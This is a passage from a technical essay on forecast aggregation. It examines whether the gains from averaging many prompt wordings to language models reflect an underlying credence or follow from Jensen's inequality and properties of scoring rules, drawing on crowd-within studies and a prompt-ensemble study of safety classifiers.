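which never falls below ρσ². With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.5, the average of 15 wordings still typically misses by 0.18, almost three times as much as with independent errors. The readings alone cannot reveal this, because an error common to all the wordings looks just like a different credence.

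Finally, the step from c to the score assumes that the errors carry no information about the facts. Suppose one wording triggers a relevant passage from the training text. The equation then counts some knowledge about the Danube as error, and the average may score better than the credence. In that case, a good score would be poor evidence of where the credence lies.

The random number generators described earlier meet all of these conditions, with a c of 0.5 on every question, yet they have no beliefs. The equation fits them because any source of varying numbers has a long-run average, and one can always call that average c.

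The ambiguity decomposition holds for any fixed number in place of the outcome, so the fact that averaging brings the readings closer to c doesn't support the case for an underlying credence either. Averaging the three Danube readings reduces their mean squared distance from 0.85, 0.6 or 0.1 by the same 0.06.

### Vul and Pashler's experiment

Psychologists inferred an internal state from an averaging gain before anyone applied that inference to language models. The clearest case is Edward Vul and Harold Pashler's experiment in *Measuring the crowd within* (2008). They asked 428 people eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. As soon as they had finished all eight, 255 of the participants were asked, without warning, to give a second, different answer to each question. The other 173 gave their second answers three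 weeks later.

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, give the mean squared errors from the original data, in squared percentage points. In the immediate group, the error was 555 for the first guesses, 638 for the second guesses and 508 for the average of each person's two guesses, which is 8.5% below the first guesses. In the three-week group, the errors were 542 for the first guesses, 610 for the second and 447 for the average, which is 17.5% below the first guesses.

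Vul and Pashler also compared the benefit of a second guess from the same person with that of a guess from someone else. Rauhut and Lorenz (2011) explain the calculation in *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*. The average guess of T different people has an expected squared error of V/T + B, where V is the variance between people and B is the squared error that would remain in an unlimited crowd. The average of two guesses from one person had the same error as this formula gives for T = 1.11 when the second guess was immediate, and for T = 1.32 when it came three weeks later. A second guess therefore reduced the error as much as adding 0.11 of another person would, or 0.32 after three weeks.

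Vul and Pashler inferred from these results that people represent what they know as an internal probability distribution, and that each guess is a sample from it. Someone might think the United States most plausibly has 20%, 30% or 40% of the world's airports, and guess 40% first and 20% later. The two guesses have partly independent errors, so their average tends to be better than either. The larger gain after three weeks fits this account, since people who have forgotten their first guess are less influenced by it when they make the second. Such a distribution would also determine a person's credence in every statement about the quantity, such as that the United States has more than a quarter of the world's airports.

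### What the improvement rules out

Part of the gain was certain in advance. The two guesses in the immediate group had an average error of 596.5, and averaging them reduced the error to 508. Their dispersion of 88.5 accounts for that whole difference. But Vul and Pashler compared the averaged guess with the first guess, which had an error of 555. Nothing guaranteed that the averaged guess would do better than the first, so the drop from 555 to 508 is an empirical finding about people.

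It rules out one simple account, in which people put everything they know into the first guess and then add noise to it when they have to produce another number. Let e be the error of the first guess and w the added noise, with a mean of zero and no relation to e. The second guess has an error of e + w, and the average of the two guesses has an error of e + w/2. The square of the latter is

e² + ew + w²/4.

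The middle term averages zero, so the average has a larger expected error than the first guess, by a quarter of the noise's variance. The second guess's expected error is larger by the full variance. In the immediate group, the first guesses had an error of 555 and the second guesses were worse by 83, so the average should have had an error of about 555 + 83/4, or 576. Its actual error was 508, so the second guess must have corrected some of the first guess's error.

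The argument assumes that the noise in the second guess is unrelated to the error in the first, which may not be true on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who has said 90% and must now give a different answer has far more room to go down than up. If the correct answer is 58%, even an arbitrary change will probably move the guess in the right direction. Some of the improvement could therefore come from people moving away from extreme first guesses without recalling anything more.

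A person who stores no distribution at all could also produce this result. Asked about airports, this person might first think of the many small airfields in the United States and say 40%, then three weeks later think of the size of China and Brazil and say 20%. Each answer depends on which facts the person happens to recall. Different facts lead to different errors, which is why the average is better than the first guess. A longer delay would make it easier to recall something new, so this account also predicts a larger gain after three weeks.

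Pashler himself helped to show how little stored knowledge such results may require. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) had asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 35 minutes. The median answers closely matched a statistical calculation from the true distribution of baking times, as if people knew that distribution. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, 2008) simulated people who could each recall only two examples. A simulated person discarded any example shorter than the time already elapsed and reported the shortest one left, or added 30% to the elapsed time if none was left. In six of eight domains, the medians of these simulated people fitted the human medians better than the calculation from the full distribution did. No simulated person knew the distribution, which appeared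 only when the researchers combined more than a hundred answers.

A defender of the internal distribution could reply that recalling a few examples is how a mind samples from a distribution, so the two accounts describe the same thing at different levels. Mozer and colleagues would have accepted this reply if their simulated people had needed about 20 examples each, but they regard someone who reasons from two as a different kind of thinker. Their simulation concerns single answers from many people, and extending it to repeated answers from one person requires assuming that people recall new examples each time. Still, it shows that averages can be accurate even if no individual has an accurate distribution.

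### The replication and later data

Steegen and colleagues preregistered their method and analysis, then repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven, using the same eight questions with updated answers. The table gives the mean squared errors from both studies. The dispersion and the error that the noise account predicts for the average can be calculated from the errors of the guesses.

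| | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Predicted average if the second guess is the first plus noise | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 576 | 88.5 |
| Original, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 559 | 129 |
| Replication, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 596 | 61 |
| Replication, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 535 | 86 |

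The average beat both guesses in both conditions of the replication, so the basic effect is solid. The benefit of waiting is less certain. Compared with the first guess, averaging reduced the error by 48 in the immediate group and by 50 in the three-week group, and that difference is well within chance. The last column suggests why waiting added so little. In both studies, the guesses differed more after three weeks, which increased the guaranteed part of the gain. But in the replication, the second guesses were also much worse than the first after the delay, by 72 compared with 26 in the immediate group, and this cancelled almost all of the extra benefit.

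If guesses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, each extra guess should reduce the expected error of the average, which is the variance divided by the number of guesses, plus a constant. Rauhut and Lorenz tested this by asking 144 participants for five guesses in a row on questions such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. The error fell with each guess on some questions, but it hardly changed on others and rose on one. Each question had only 48 respondents, so chance may explain part of this. Rauhut and Lorenz suggest that people sometimes become more convinced of their first guess, or make increasingly wild ones. They also object to treating 0.11 and 0.32 as fixed rates for converting one person's extra guesses into guesses from other people, because that would imply that one person, asked often enough, eventually does as well as an unlimited crowd.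 They estimate that averaging unlimited guesses from one person is about as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.28 people.

A much larger data set supports the idea that people have a stable opinion, though not that the opinion is accurate. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed almost 1.2 million guesses that customers of a Dutch casino chain made in competitions to estimate the number of objects in a giant champagne glass. They model each guess, on a logarithmic scale, as the sum of the true value, a bias shared by everyone, a bias specific to the person, and random noise. The first three parts together correspond to c in the credence equation, and the noise corresponds to e. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise. The personal biases had about twice the variance of the noise, so the value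 a person's average settled on was often far from the true one.

If c were fixed and the errors were independent, the correlation between a person's two guesses would be the same after a minute as after a month. But in the casino data, it fell from more than 0.8 for guesses made at the same time to about 0.5 for guesses made several weeks apart. Either guesses made close together share some of their noise, or the opinion itself drifts. We can't tell which from these data, because customers chose when to guess again and were free to discuss the glass with others.

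### The same inference for language models

In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to language models, citing Vul and Pashler. They asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fit in a measuring cup, and drew 30 answers to each question. For every model, the median of the 30 was more accurate than the greedy answer, which a model produces by always picking the most probable next token. The researchers take this as a sign that the models "encode a world model", an internal representation of how things are.

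The plain mean did much worse than the median, and for nine of the ten models it was less accurate than the greedy answer on the marble questions. For Llama 2 70B, the average error was 29 times the true value for greedy answers, more than 4,500 times for means and about half the true value for medians. A few very large answers can ruin a mean but barely affect a median, whether or not the rest come from a world model. Chuang and colleagues consider whether this explains the benefit, but they found no consistent link between its size and the skewness or variance of the answers, and they leave the mechanism open. The mean's poor performance is awkward for the simple credence model, because errors that average zero should cancel in a mean, and on this scale they did not.

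Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked recent models to give five estimates in a single answer, each with a weight. In one example, a model gave 2% when asked directly how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. Over many problems this format did not reliably improve accuracy, and in one experiment, asking for weights as well as estimates increased the average error on probability calculations by 2.75 percentage points. This is consistent with Jensen's inequality, which compares the average with the five estimates, not with the direct answer. Jhang points out that the five estimates depend on one another, since the model writes each with the earlier ones in view. Some of Vul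 and Pashler's participants, by contrast, waited three weeks between estimates.

*Mapping from Meaning* comes closest to the credence model for prompts. It proposes that models are poorly calibrated partly because they are sensitive to wording. A model learns from sequences of tokens, and may overfit to particular phrasings instead of learning how answers depend on meaning. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" mean the same thing, so they should produce the same spread of answers, but they may not. As a remedy, the paper proposes dividing a fixed number of samples among several paraphrases.

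The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Base and Chat versions of Llama 2, all of which are several generations old. Base was trained only to predict text, while Chat was trained further on human feedback. Each model answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions. The researchers converted the answers to each question into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and used the variance of those lists to measure the model's uncertainty. They then calculated how often a wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a right one, which is known as AUROC and would be 50% by chance. The researchers call this calibration, but it is closer to resolution because it measures how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones.

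| | 12 answers to one wording | 2 answers to each of 6 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 2 Base, TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Llama 2 Base, Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |

In a separate comparison on GPT-3.5, paraphrasing improved the AUROC without making the answers less accurate. Sampling more randomly from one wording also improved it, but made the answers somewhat less accurate. Llama 2's Base model gained almost nothing from paraphrases, while its Chat model gained four to five points. Someone who believes in latent credences could argue that Llama 2 acquired them when it learned to predict text, and that later training made them harder to read from a single prompt. On both sets of questions, paraphrasing closed about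 half of the gap between the Chat model and the Base model, though this comparison is rough because the two models do not get the same questions right.

But the improvement does not require a credence. If a model answers from different associations under different wordings, its answers will probably agree more often on questions where most of those associations are correct. Twelve answers to one wording can agree because that wording favours a particular mistake, which other wordings may expose. Disagreement across paraphrases would then be a good sign of error even if nothing in the model corresponded to a single degree of belief.

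*Mapping from Meaning* uses the term "true response distribution", which sounds like a latent state, for the average of the model's distributions under all the wordings of a meaning, assuming every wording is equally likely. It then applies a theorem about long-run averages to show that sampling evenly from the wordings approaches that average. The same convergence would occur with the random number generators, so it does not show that the model contains a state with that value, or that such a state produced the answers.

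The researchers claim that sampling across paraphrases gives a better measure of uncertainty, and that the Chat model is more sensitive to wording than the Base model. They take this sensitivity as evidence that some models fail to reason consistently about what a question means. They do not claim that the gain points to an underlying credence. That view instead requires one stable attitude to the question's meaning to underlie all the varying answers.

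## Which scores and comparisons the guarantee covers

Jensen's inequality puts no conditions on the predictors, which can be correlated, biased or as uninformed as the random number generators. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if someone treats the brightness of each firefly as an estimate of some quantity, the squared-error identity holds for the fireflies just as it does for experts. Averaging also helped biased people in a sports betting study that Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed. The experimenters had changed the available information to make the participants' predictions more biased. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it did better than the individuals in it in every version of the experiment.

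The inequality requires a convex loss, but convexity alone doesn't ensure a positive gain. On a yes-no question, the distance |p − y| is a straight line in p, which counts as convex, so the average prediction has a loss equal to the members' average loss. If the Danube statement is true, the three predictions miss by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, an average of 0.4, and the average prediction also misses by 0.4. A positive gain is certain only if the members differ and the loss is strictly convex, meaning that its curve runs below the straight line between any two of its points. Brier loss and log loss are both strictly convex.

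### A proper rule that is not convex

The spherical score, for which higher is better, is

p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) if the statement is true, and

(1 − p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²) if it is false.

We can show that the rule is proper by drawing the report as an arrow with coordinates (p, 1 − p). Dividing by the square root scales the arrow to length 1. A forecaster who holds probability q expects a score of q times the scaled arrow's first coordinate plus (1 − q) times its second. Because the arrow's length is fixed, this sum is largest when the arrow points in the same direction as (q, 1 − q), which happens only if p = q.

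Yet averaging can make the spherical score worse, as it does here for predictions of 0 and 0.2 if the statement is true:

| | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|
| Member at 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Member at 0.2 | 0.243 | 0.970 |
| Members' average score | 0.121 | 0.985 |
| Score of the average, 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.994 |

Mattei and Garreau calculate that the spherical loss (the score with its sign reversed) is convex where a prediction gives the actual outcome a probability above about 0.36, and concave below that. The guarantee therefore holds if every member gives the actual outcome at least that probability, but it can fail when members are confidently wrong.

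A proper score still gives a weaker guarantee. Someone who holds exactly the average probability expects it to score at least as well as any other report, including each member's. In the example, a person who holds 0.1 expects averaging to lose 0.011 with probability 0.1 and to gain 0.009 with probability 0.9, for an expected gain of about 0.007. This guarantee covers only what that person expects, whereas a convex loss guarantees that averaging does no harm whatever the outcome.

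### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of questions a predictor gets right if a probability above 0.5 counts as the answer "true" and one below 0.5 as "false". Suppose three members give a true statement 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1. Two of the three are right, but their average is 0.4, which is wrong. Averaging therefore reduces accuracy on this question from 67% to zero, even though it lowers the Brier loss from the members' average of 0.405 to 0.36. If the statement were false, averaging would raise accuracy from 33% to 100%.

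Accuracy behaves this way because it ignores how far a prediction is from 0.5. Its loss is a step that drops from 1 to 0, and a step is not convex. *Generalized Ambiguity Decompositions for Classification with Applications in Active Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) extends the ambiguity decomposition to this loss, among others. But the term that replaces the dispersion cannot have the same properties, because the gain from averaging depends on the answer and can be negative. In the example, averaging changes the accuracy by −2/3 if the statement is true and by +2/3 if it is false.

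A rise in accuracy after averaging is therefore an empirical finding about the predictors, unlike a drop below the members' average Brier loss. It shows that the average tends to fall on the right side of 0.5 more often than its members do, which could happen with or without a latent credence.

### Calibration

Each question has its own loss, so a guarantee that holds for every question also holds for the total loss. The guarantee doesn't extend to calibration, which compares the probability given to a group of statements with how often those statements turn out to be true. Averaging moves statements between groups, and Jensen's inequality doesn't limit how often the statements in the new groups are true.

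Averaging can even spoil perfect calibration. Suppose 50 of 100 statements are true, and two forecasters each have their own clue about every statement. Each clue points the right way 80% of the time, independently of the other. A forecaster whose clue points to "true" says 0.8, and one whose clue points to "false" says 0.2, so both are calibrated. The typical result is:

| | Statements | True | Share true | Average forecast |
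|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.8 | 34 | 32 | 94% | 0.8 |
| One says 0.8, the other 0.2 | 32 | 16 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Both say 0.2 | 34 | 2 | 6% | 0.2 |

When the average is 0.8, the statement is true 94% of the time, so the average is underconfident. Two independent clues that agree are stronger evidence than either alone, but the average of 0.8 and 0.8 is just 0.8. Averaging still lowers the Brier loss, from 0.16 to 0.1312, because resolution rises more (from 0.09 to 0.1324) than miscalibration does (from 0 to 0.0136).

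Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that if forecasters are calibrated and sometimes differ, any average that gives each of them a positive weight expresses too much uncertainty. Other statisticians had already shown that such averages are not calibrated for yes-no questions. Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem covers both those questions and forecasts of numerical quantities.

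*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) calculates the size of the effect. A forecaster who believes a probability p expects a Brier loss of p(1 − p). For calibrated members, this expected loss matches the actual loss in the long run. Averaging lowers the actual loss by the dispersion and raises the expected loss by the same amount, because a probability nearer 0.5 implies more uncertainty. The gap between the two losses is therefore twice the average dispersion. In the example, the two forecasts have a dispersion of 0.09 on the 32 statements where they disagree and zero on the rest, which is 0.0288 on average. The averaged forecasts have an expected loss of 0.1888 and an actual loss of 0.1312, a difference of 0.0576, which is twice 0.0288.

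However, averaging improves the calibration of some overconfident forecasters. If the two forecasters have the same clues but say 0.94 and 0.06, each is overconfident, because only 80% of the statements they rate at 0.94 are true. Their average is almost perfectly calibrated, because 94% of statements are true when it is 0.94 and half are true when it is 0.5. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this helps explain why averaging works so well in practice, where individual forecasts are often overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes several remedies for an underconfident average, such as dropping some forecasts or transforming the average.

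### A matching pool for every proper rule

Plain averaging made the spherical score worse, but probabilities can be combined in other ways. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule for yes-no questions has a matching pooling method. With that method, the pooled probability never scores worse than the members do on average, and its gain over that average is the same whether the statement is true or false.

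The proof uses scores for which higher is better, so the Brier and log scores here are the losses with a minus sign. Let s(p, y) be the score for reporting p when the outcome is y, and let G(q) be the score that a forecaster who holds q expects from reporting q. If the same forecaster reports some other number p, the expected score is

q × s(p, 1) + (1 − q) × s(p, 0).

For a fixed p, this is a straight line in q. Because the rule is strictly proper, the line touches the curve G at q = p and lies below it everywhere else. A curve that lies above all of its tangent lines in this way is convex, so G is convex. If g(p) is the slope of G at p, the score is the height of the tangent line at the outcome:

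s(p, y) = G(p) + g(p)(y − p).

The matched pool, p\*, is the probability at which the slope of G equals the average of the slopes at the members' probabilities:

g(p\*) = average of g(pᵢ).

Exactly one such probability always exists, because the slope of G rises continuously and so takes each value between the members' lowest and highest slopes once.

The gain is s(p\*, y) minus the average of s(pᵢ, y). In the first of these, y is multiplied by g(p\*), and in the second by the average of g(pᵢ). The two multipliers are equal, so y cancels, leaving

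gain = average of [G(p\*) − G(pᵢ) − g(pᵢ)(p\* − pᵢ)].

Each bracket is the height of the curve at p\* above the tangent line at pᵢ. This height, called a Bregman divergence, is never negative and is zero only if pᵢ = p\*. The gain is therefore positive unless all the members agree.

For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which has slope 2p − 1. Averaging the slopes is the same as averaging the probabilities, so the matched pool is the ordinary average. Each bracket becomes (p\* − pᵢ)², so the gain equals the dispersion, as in the ambiguity decomposition.

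For the log score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its slope is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. The matched pool is therefore the probability whose log-odds are the average of the members' log-odds. This is the normalized geometric mean,

p\* = A / (A + B),

where A is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for "true" and B is the geometric mean of their probabilities for "false". Dividing by A + B makes the two pooled probabilities sum to 1. For the Danube predictions, A is 0.5451 and B is 0.3037, so p\* is 0.642. Under log loss, the two ways of pooling compare as follows:

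| | Pooled probability | Gain if true | Gain if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.600 | 0.096 | 0.276 |
| Normalized geometric mean | 0.642 | 0.164 | 0.164 |

Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that the matched pool has the largest guaranteed gain, meaning the gain under the less favourable outcome. If some other report did at least as well under both outcomes, a forecaster who held p\* would expect to score at least as well by giving that report instead, and the rule would not be strictly proper. They describe an agent who hires experts to help with a forecast and pays them by the same rule that sets the agent's own reward. With the matched pool, the agent makes the same profit under either outcome. Other pools can gain more under one outcome, as the ordinary average does here if the statement is false.

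The matched pool for the spherical score combines forecasts of 0 and 0.2 into about 0.114. This scores 0.128 if the statement is true and 0.992 if it is false, a gain of about 0.007 in both cases. With three or more outcomes, some proper rules have no matched pool for certain sets of forecasts, but the Brier, log and spherical rules always do.

These results extend the arithmetic explanation to continuous, strictly proper rules that are not convex. They also make it harder to treat a pooled probability as the model's credence. The same three answers pool to 0.6 under the Brier score and 0.642 under the log score. A latent credence could not have both values, and the scoring rule determines which one we get. To prefer either value as an estimate of the credence, we would need evidence about how the wording affects the answers, such as whether the errors average to zero in probabilities or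 in log-odds.

Other researchers had found parts of this pattern earlier. Hansen's *Combining Predictors* (2000) describes an ambiguity decomposition for the geometric pool, developed with Anders Krogh, who co-authored the original identity. As with squared error, the ambiguity can be estimated from questions without known answers. Krüger shows that the gain from ordinary averaging doesn't depend on the outcome under any kernel score. Kernel scores are a family of proper rules that includes the Brier score but not the log score. He also writes the gain in terms of the differences between pairs of members. For the Danube predictions, the squared differences are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.36, and dividing their sum by the square of the number of members gives 0.54/9 = 0.06, the dispersion.

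### Pettigrew's generalization

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew approached the problem from the other direction in *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023). He kept the ordinary average and asked which measures of distance could replace the squared difference in Page's theorem. For a strictly convex function φ with a continuous slope φ′, the Bregman divergence from an estimate a to the truth t is

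d(a, t) = φ(a) − φ(t) − φ′(t)(a − t).

With φ(x) = x², this is the squared difference. For any such φ, the distance from the average estimate to the truth equals the average distance from the estimates to the truth, minus the average distance from the estimates to their own average (the diversity term). This holds because the last term of d is linear in a, so its value at the average estimate equals the average of its values at the individual estimates. The diversity term equals the average of φ(aᵢ) minus φ of the average estimate, so it does not depend on the truth.

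Suppose φ(x) = x ln x, and one person guesses that a jar of 100 sweets contains 50 while another guesses 200. The distances of these guesses from the truth are 15.3 and 38.6, which average 27.0. The average guess, 125, has a distance of 2.9. The difference, 24.1, is the diversity of the guesses.

David Pfau had already proved that the theorem holds for every Bregman divergence. Pettigrew added that it holds for no other measure. If the theorem holds for a measure, the mean of any set of estimates must be the point with the smallest average distance from them, and an earlier result shows that only Bregman divergences have this property.

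Pettigrew's theorem does not imply that the gain from ordinary averaging is constant under log loss, because he measures divergence from the estimate to the truth, whereas the loss in a scoring rule is the divergence from the truth to the forecast. The order doesn't matter for the squared difference, but it does for the function G that belongs to the log score. Pettigrew's order then gives an infinite distance for every probability strictly between 0 and 1, because the slope of G is infinite at 0 and 1.

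The order also affects what counts as diversity. In the jar example, the average distance from the guesses to their mean is 24.1, but from the mean to the guesses it is 27.9. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem II* (2023) points out that the squared difference is the only symmetric Bregman divergence, so under all the others these two definitions of diversity can give different values. One group can then be more diverse than another by one definition and less diverse by the other.

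Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, reaches a similar limit for losses in general. Among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only Bregman divergences and versions of them with the variables rescaled can be split into noise in the outcomes, the error of a central prediction, and a variance that doesn't depend on the outcomes. Absolute error and classification error have no such decomposition, which explains why earlier attempts to find one failed.

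### Whether larger ensembles keep improving

Jensen's inequality compares an ensemble with its individual members, but an experimenter may also want to know whether 15 prompts will do better than 14. Mattei and Garreau first show, without assuming anything about the members, that with any convex loss, removing one at random does not improve the expected score. This is because the average of several predictions equals the average of the smaller averages obtained by leaving out one prediction at a time. For the Danube, these smaller averages are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.45. If the statement is true, their Brier losses are 0.0625, 0.16 and 0.3025, which average 0.175, compared with 0.16 for the full ensemble.

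Adding a particular member can still make the score worse. Starting with 0.9, then adding 0.6 and then 0.3, raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.0625 to 0.16. To guarantee that the expected loss never rises as the ensemble grows, Mattei and Garreau assume that the members are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent predictions from the same source are exchangeable, and so are prompts drawn in random order from a fixed list. In random order, the expected loss for the Danube falls from 0.22 with one prompt to 0.175 with two and 0.16 with three.

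Adding a member to the average can worsen the expected score even when all members individually have the same distribution. If the first two members are independent and the third copies the first, the third adds no information but gives the first twice the weight of the second. The variance of the average then rises from 1/2 to 5/9 of a single member's variance, and the expected Brier loss rises with it.

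For exchangeable members with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the nth member lowers the expected Brier loss by

(1 − ρ)σ² / (n(n − 1)).

With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.5, adding a second prompt lowers the loss by about 0.016, and adding a fifteenth lowers it by about 0.00015. The same formula applies to the random number generators, so a loss that falls quickly and then levels off does not by itself show that the average is closing in on a credence.

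For losses that are not convex, Mattei and Garreau assume that the members are independent and have the same distribution, so their average settles on a fixed value as the ensemble grows. If the loss is smooth, adding members to a large ensemble keeps improving it when the loss is strictly convex at that value and keeps making it worse when the loss is strictly concave there. Under the spherical score, an ensemble whose average settles on a probability below 0.36 for the actual outcome will therefore eventually get worse as it grows.

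Accuracy follows a similar pattern under further conditions on the distribution of the predictions. Adding members then eventually makes the ensemble more likely to give the answer it converges on, whether that answer is right or wrong. Without those conditions, accuracy can go up and down indefinitely. For example, if each member independently votes "true" or "false", is right 60% of the time, and a tie counts as a mistake, then one voter is right with probability 0.6, two with 0.36, and three with 0.648. The French mathematician Condorcet noticed this problem with even numbers of voters in 1785.

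Mattei and Garreau tested the theory on a neural network that classified 443 images of skin lesions as melanoma or a benign growth. The network randomly switched off some of its units on each run, so repeated runs produced different predictions to average. Averaging more runs lowered the log loss, both for images the ensemble would eventually classify correctly and for those it would get wrong. Accuracy improved on the first group and declined on the second, with no clear trend overall.

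## How much of the measured prompt-ensemble gain is guaranteed

Weng and colleagues compared a prompt ensemble with each of its members, so their results let us separate the guaranteed part of the gain from the rest. Seven vision-language models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, labelled inputs from two benchmarks as safe or unsafe, giving 14 comparisons. UnsafeBench has 8,109 training images and 2,037 test images. HoliSafe-Bench has 4,031 images, each paired with a user's query. Roughly 40% of the inputs in each benchmark are unsafe.

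Of the 15 prompts, five asked for the U or S label alone, five allowed a short explanation after it, and five allowed an explanation in a set format. The kind of output mattered less than the phrasing, since 87% of the variance between prompts was among prompts with the same kind of output.

The mean of the 15 probabilities had a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 comparisons, although the researchers used the correct answers to pick that prompt. The mean also had a lower calibration error than the best-calibrated prompt in 10 of the 14. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the predictions into 15 bands by probability and found the gap in each band between the average prediction and the share of inputs that were unsafe. They averaged these gaps, giving more weight to bands with more inputs.

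### What Jensen's inequality settles

Jensen's inequality guarantees that the mean prediction's log loss is no higher than the average of the 15 prompts' log losses, but the size of the gain depends on the labels. Over the 14 comparisons, the mean prediction's log loss was 0.684 and the prompts' average was 1.592.

Under Brier loss, the size of the gain would have been certain too. The standard deviations that Weng and colleagues measured give a minimum for it, because the average of the squared standard deviations is at least the square of their average (Jensen's inequality again). Averaging must therefore have lowered the Brier loss by at least 0.024 for Qwen3-VL-30B on UnsafeBench, where predictions varied least across prompts, and by at least 0.089 for Llama 3.2 on HoliSafe-Bench, where they varied most. In the second case, the averaged predictions were also the worst at separating unsafe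 inputs from safe ones.

Weng and colleagues also found that prompts made more mistakes on inputs whose probabilities varied more across prompts, which is partly guaranteed by arithmetic. When prompts disagree about an input, some of them must be wrong whatever the answer is. For Qwen3-VL-8B on UnsafeBench, the error rate was 16.6% in the least variable tenth of inputs and 45.8% in the most variable tenth. In the most variable tenth, 35.7% of the prompts on average disagreed with the majority, so the error rate could not have been lower than that.

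By contrast, the mean is guaranteed to beat the best prompt only if the averaging gain exceeds that prompt's lead over the average prompt. For Gemma 3 on UnsafeBench, the average prompt had a log loss of 2.530 and the best prompt 1.723, a lead of 0.807. The averaging gain was 1.876, so the mean won easily. For Qwen3-VL-30B on HoliSafe-Bench, the best prompt had a similar lead of 0.791, but the gain was only 0.600, so the best prompt won. The mean beat the best prompt in 13 of 14 cases because the prompts usually disagreed a lot compared with how much they differed in quality. That is a fact about these models, but it doesn't require them to have credences, since the average of the random number generators also beat the best generator.

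### Overconfidence

The prompts' disagreement added so much to their average log loss because they were overconfident. Weng and colleagues measured confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p. They found that the prompt with the median log loss in each comparison had a confidence 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points higher than its accuracy. With Gemma 3 on UnsafeBench, this prompt was 99.1% confident on average but right only 74.9% of the time, and it made 94.5% of its mistakes with over 90% confidence. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence has a log loss of 4.61, while a prediction of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69 whichever answer is right.

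Averaging pulls such extreme values inward. Confidence, max(p, 1 − p), is a V-shaped, and therefore convex, function of p. By Jensen's inequality, the confidence of the average can't exceed the average confidence, and it is lower whenever the prompts fall on both sides of 0.5. This happens whether or not the model is overconfident. It would worsen the calibration of an underconfident model, but these models were overconfident.

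Even a prompt with no information can improve the ensemble's log loss. Suppose 14 prompts all give one label a probability of 0.99, and a fifteenth always gives every label 0.5. If the 14 are right, adding the fifteenth lowers the average to 0.957 and raises the log loss from 0.010 to 0.044. If they are wrong, adding it raises the average probability of the correct label from 0.01 to 0.043 and cuts the log loss from 4.61 to 3.15. The fifteenth prompt therefore lowers the expected log loss if the others are wrong more than about 2.3% of the time.

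In the experiment, the prompt with the lowest log loss on the training images mislabelled 58.7% of them for Qwen3-VL-8B and 51.5% for Gemma 3, while a typical prompt mislabelled about 30%. It had the lowest loss because it was less confident in its mistakes. Across the 15 prompts, log loss correlated strongly with the share of a prompt's mistakes that were confident (0.92 and 0.83 for the two models), and hardly at all with how well the prompt ranked unsafe images above safe ones. The "best" single prompt under log loss can therefore be the least confident one, which makes it a weaker baseline than "best" suggests.

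Weng and colleagues also compared 13 ways of combining the probabilities without labels. The plain mean had the lowest log loss in 12 of the 14 comparisons, with an average rank of 1.9, compared with 9.8 for averaging the log-odds and 11.1 for the median. If ten prompts give 0.99 and five give 0.01, the mean is 0.66, the log-odds average converts to 0.82 and the median is 0.99, so in a case like this the more cautious rules are the ones that ranked better. The log-odds average is the matching pool for log loss and has the largest guaranteed gain, but a larger guarantee does not ensure a larger gain in practice. The median did worst here, although it beat the mean in Chuang and colleagues' marble questions. Which summary scores best depends on the shape of the errors and on the score, so the plain mean's success is weak evidence that it lies closest to a credence.

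### Constant predictions

If much of the gain comes from lower confidence, a prediction with no confidence is a useful control. Weng and colleagues compared the mean with two constant predictions, 0.5 for every input and 0.403 for every input. The second is the share of UnsafeBench training images that are unsafe. The table shows log losses averaged over the seven models.

| | UnsafeBench | HoliSafe-Bench |
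|---|---|---|
| Average single prompt | 1.390 | 1.795 |
| Best single prompt, chosen with the answers | 0.968 | 1.057 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
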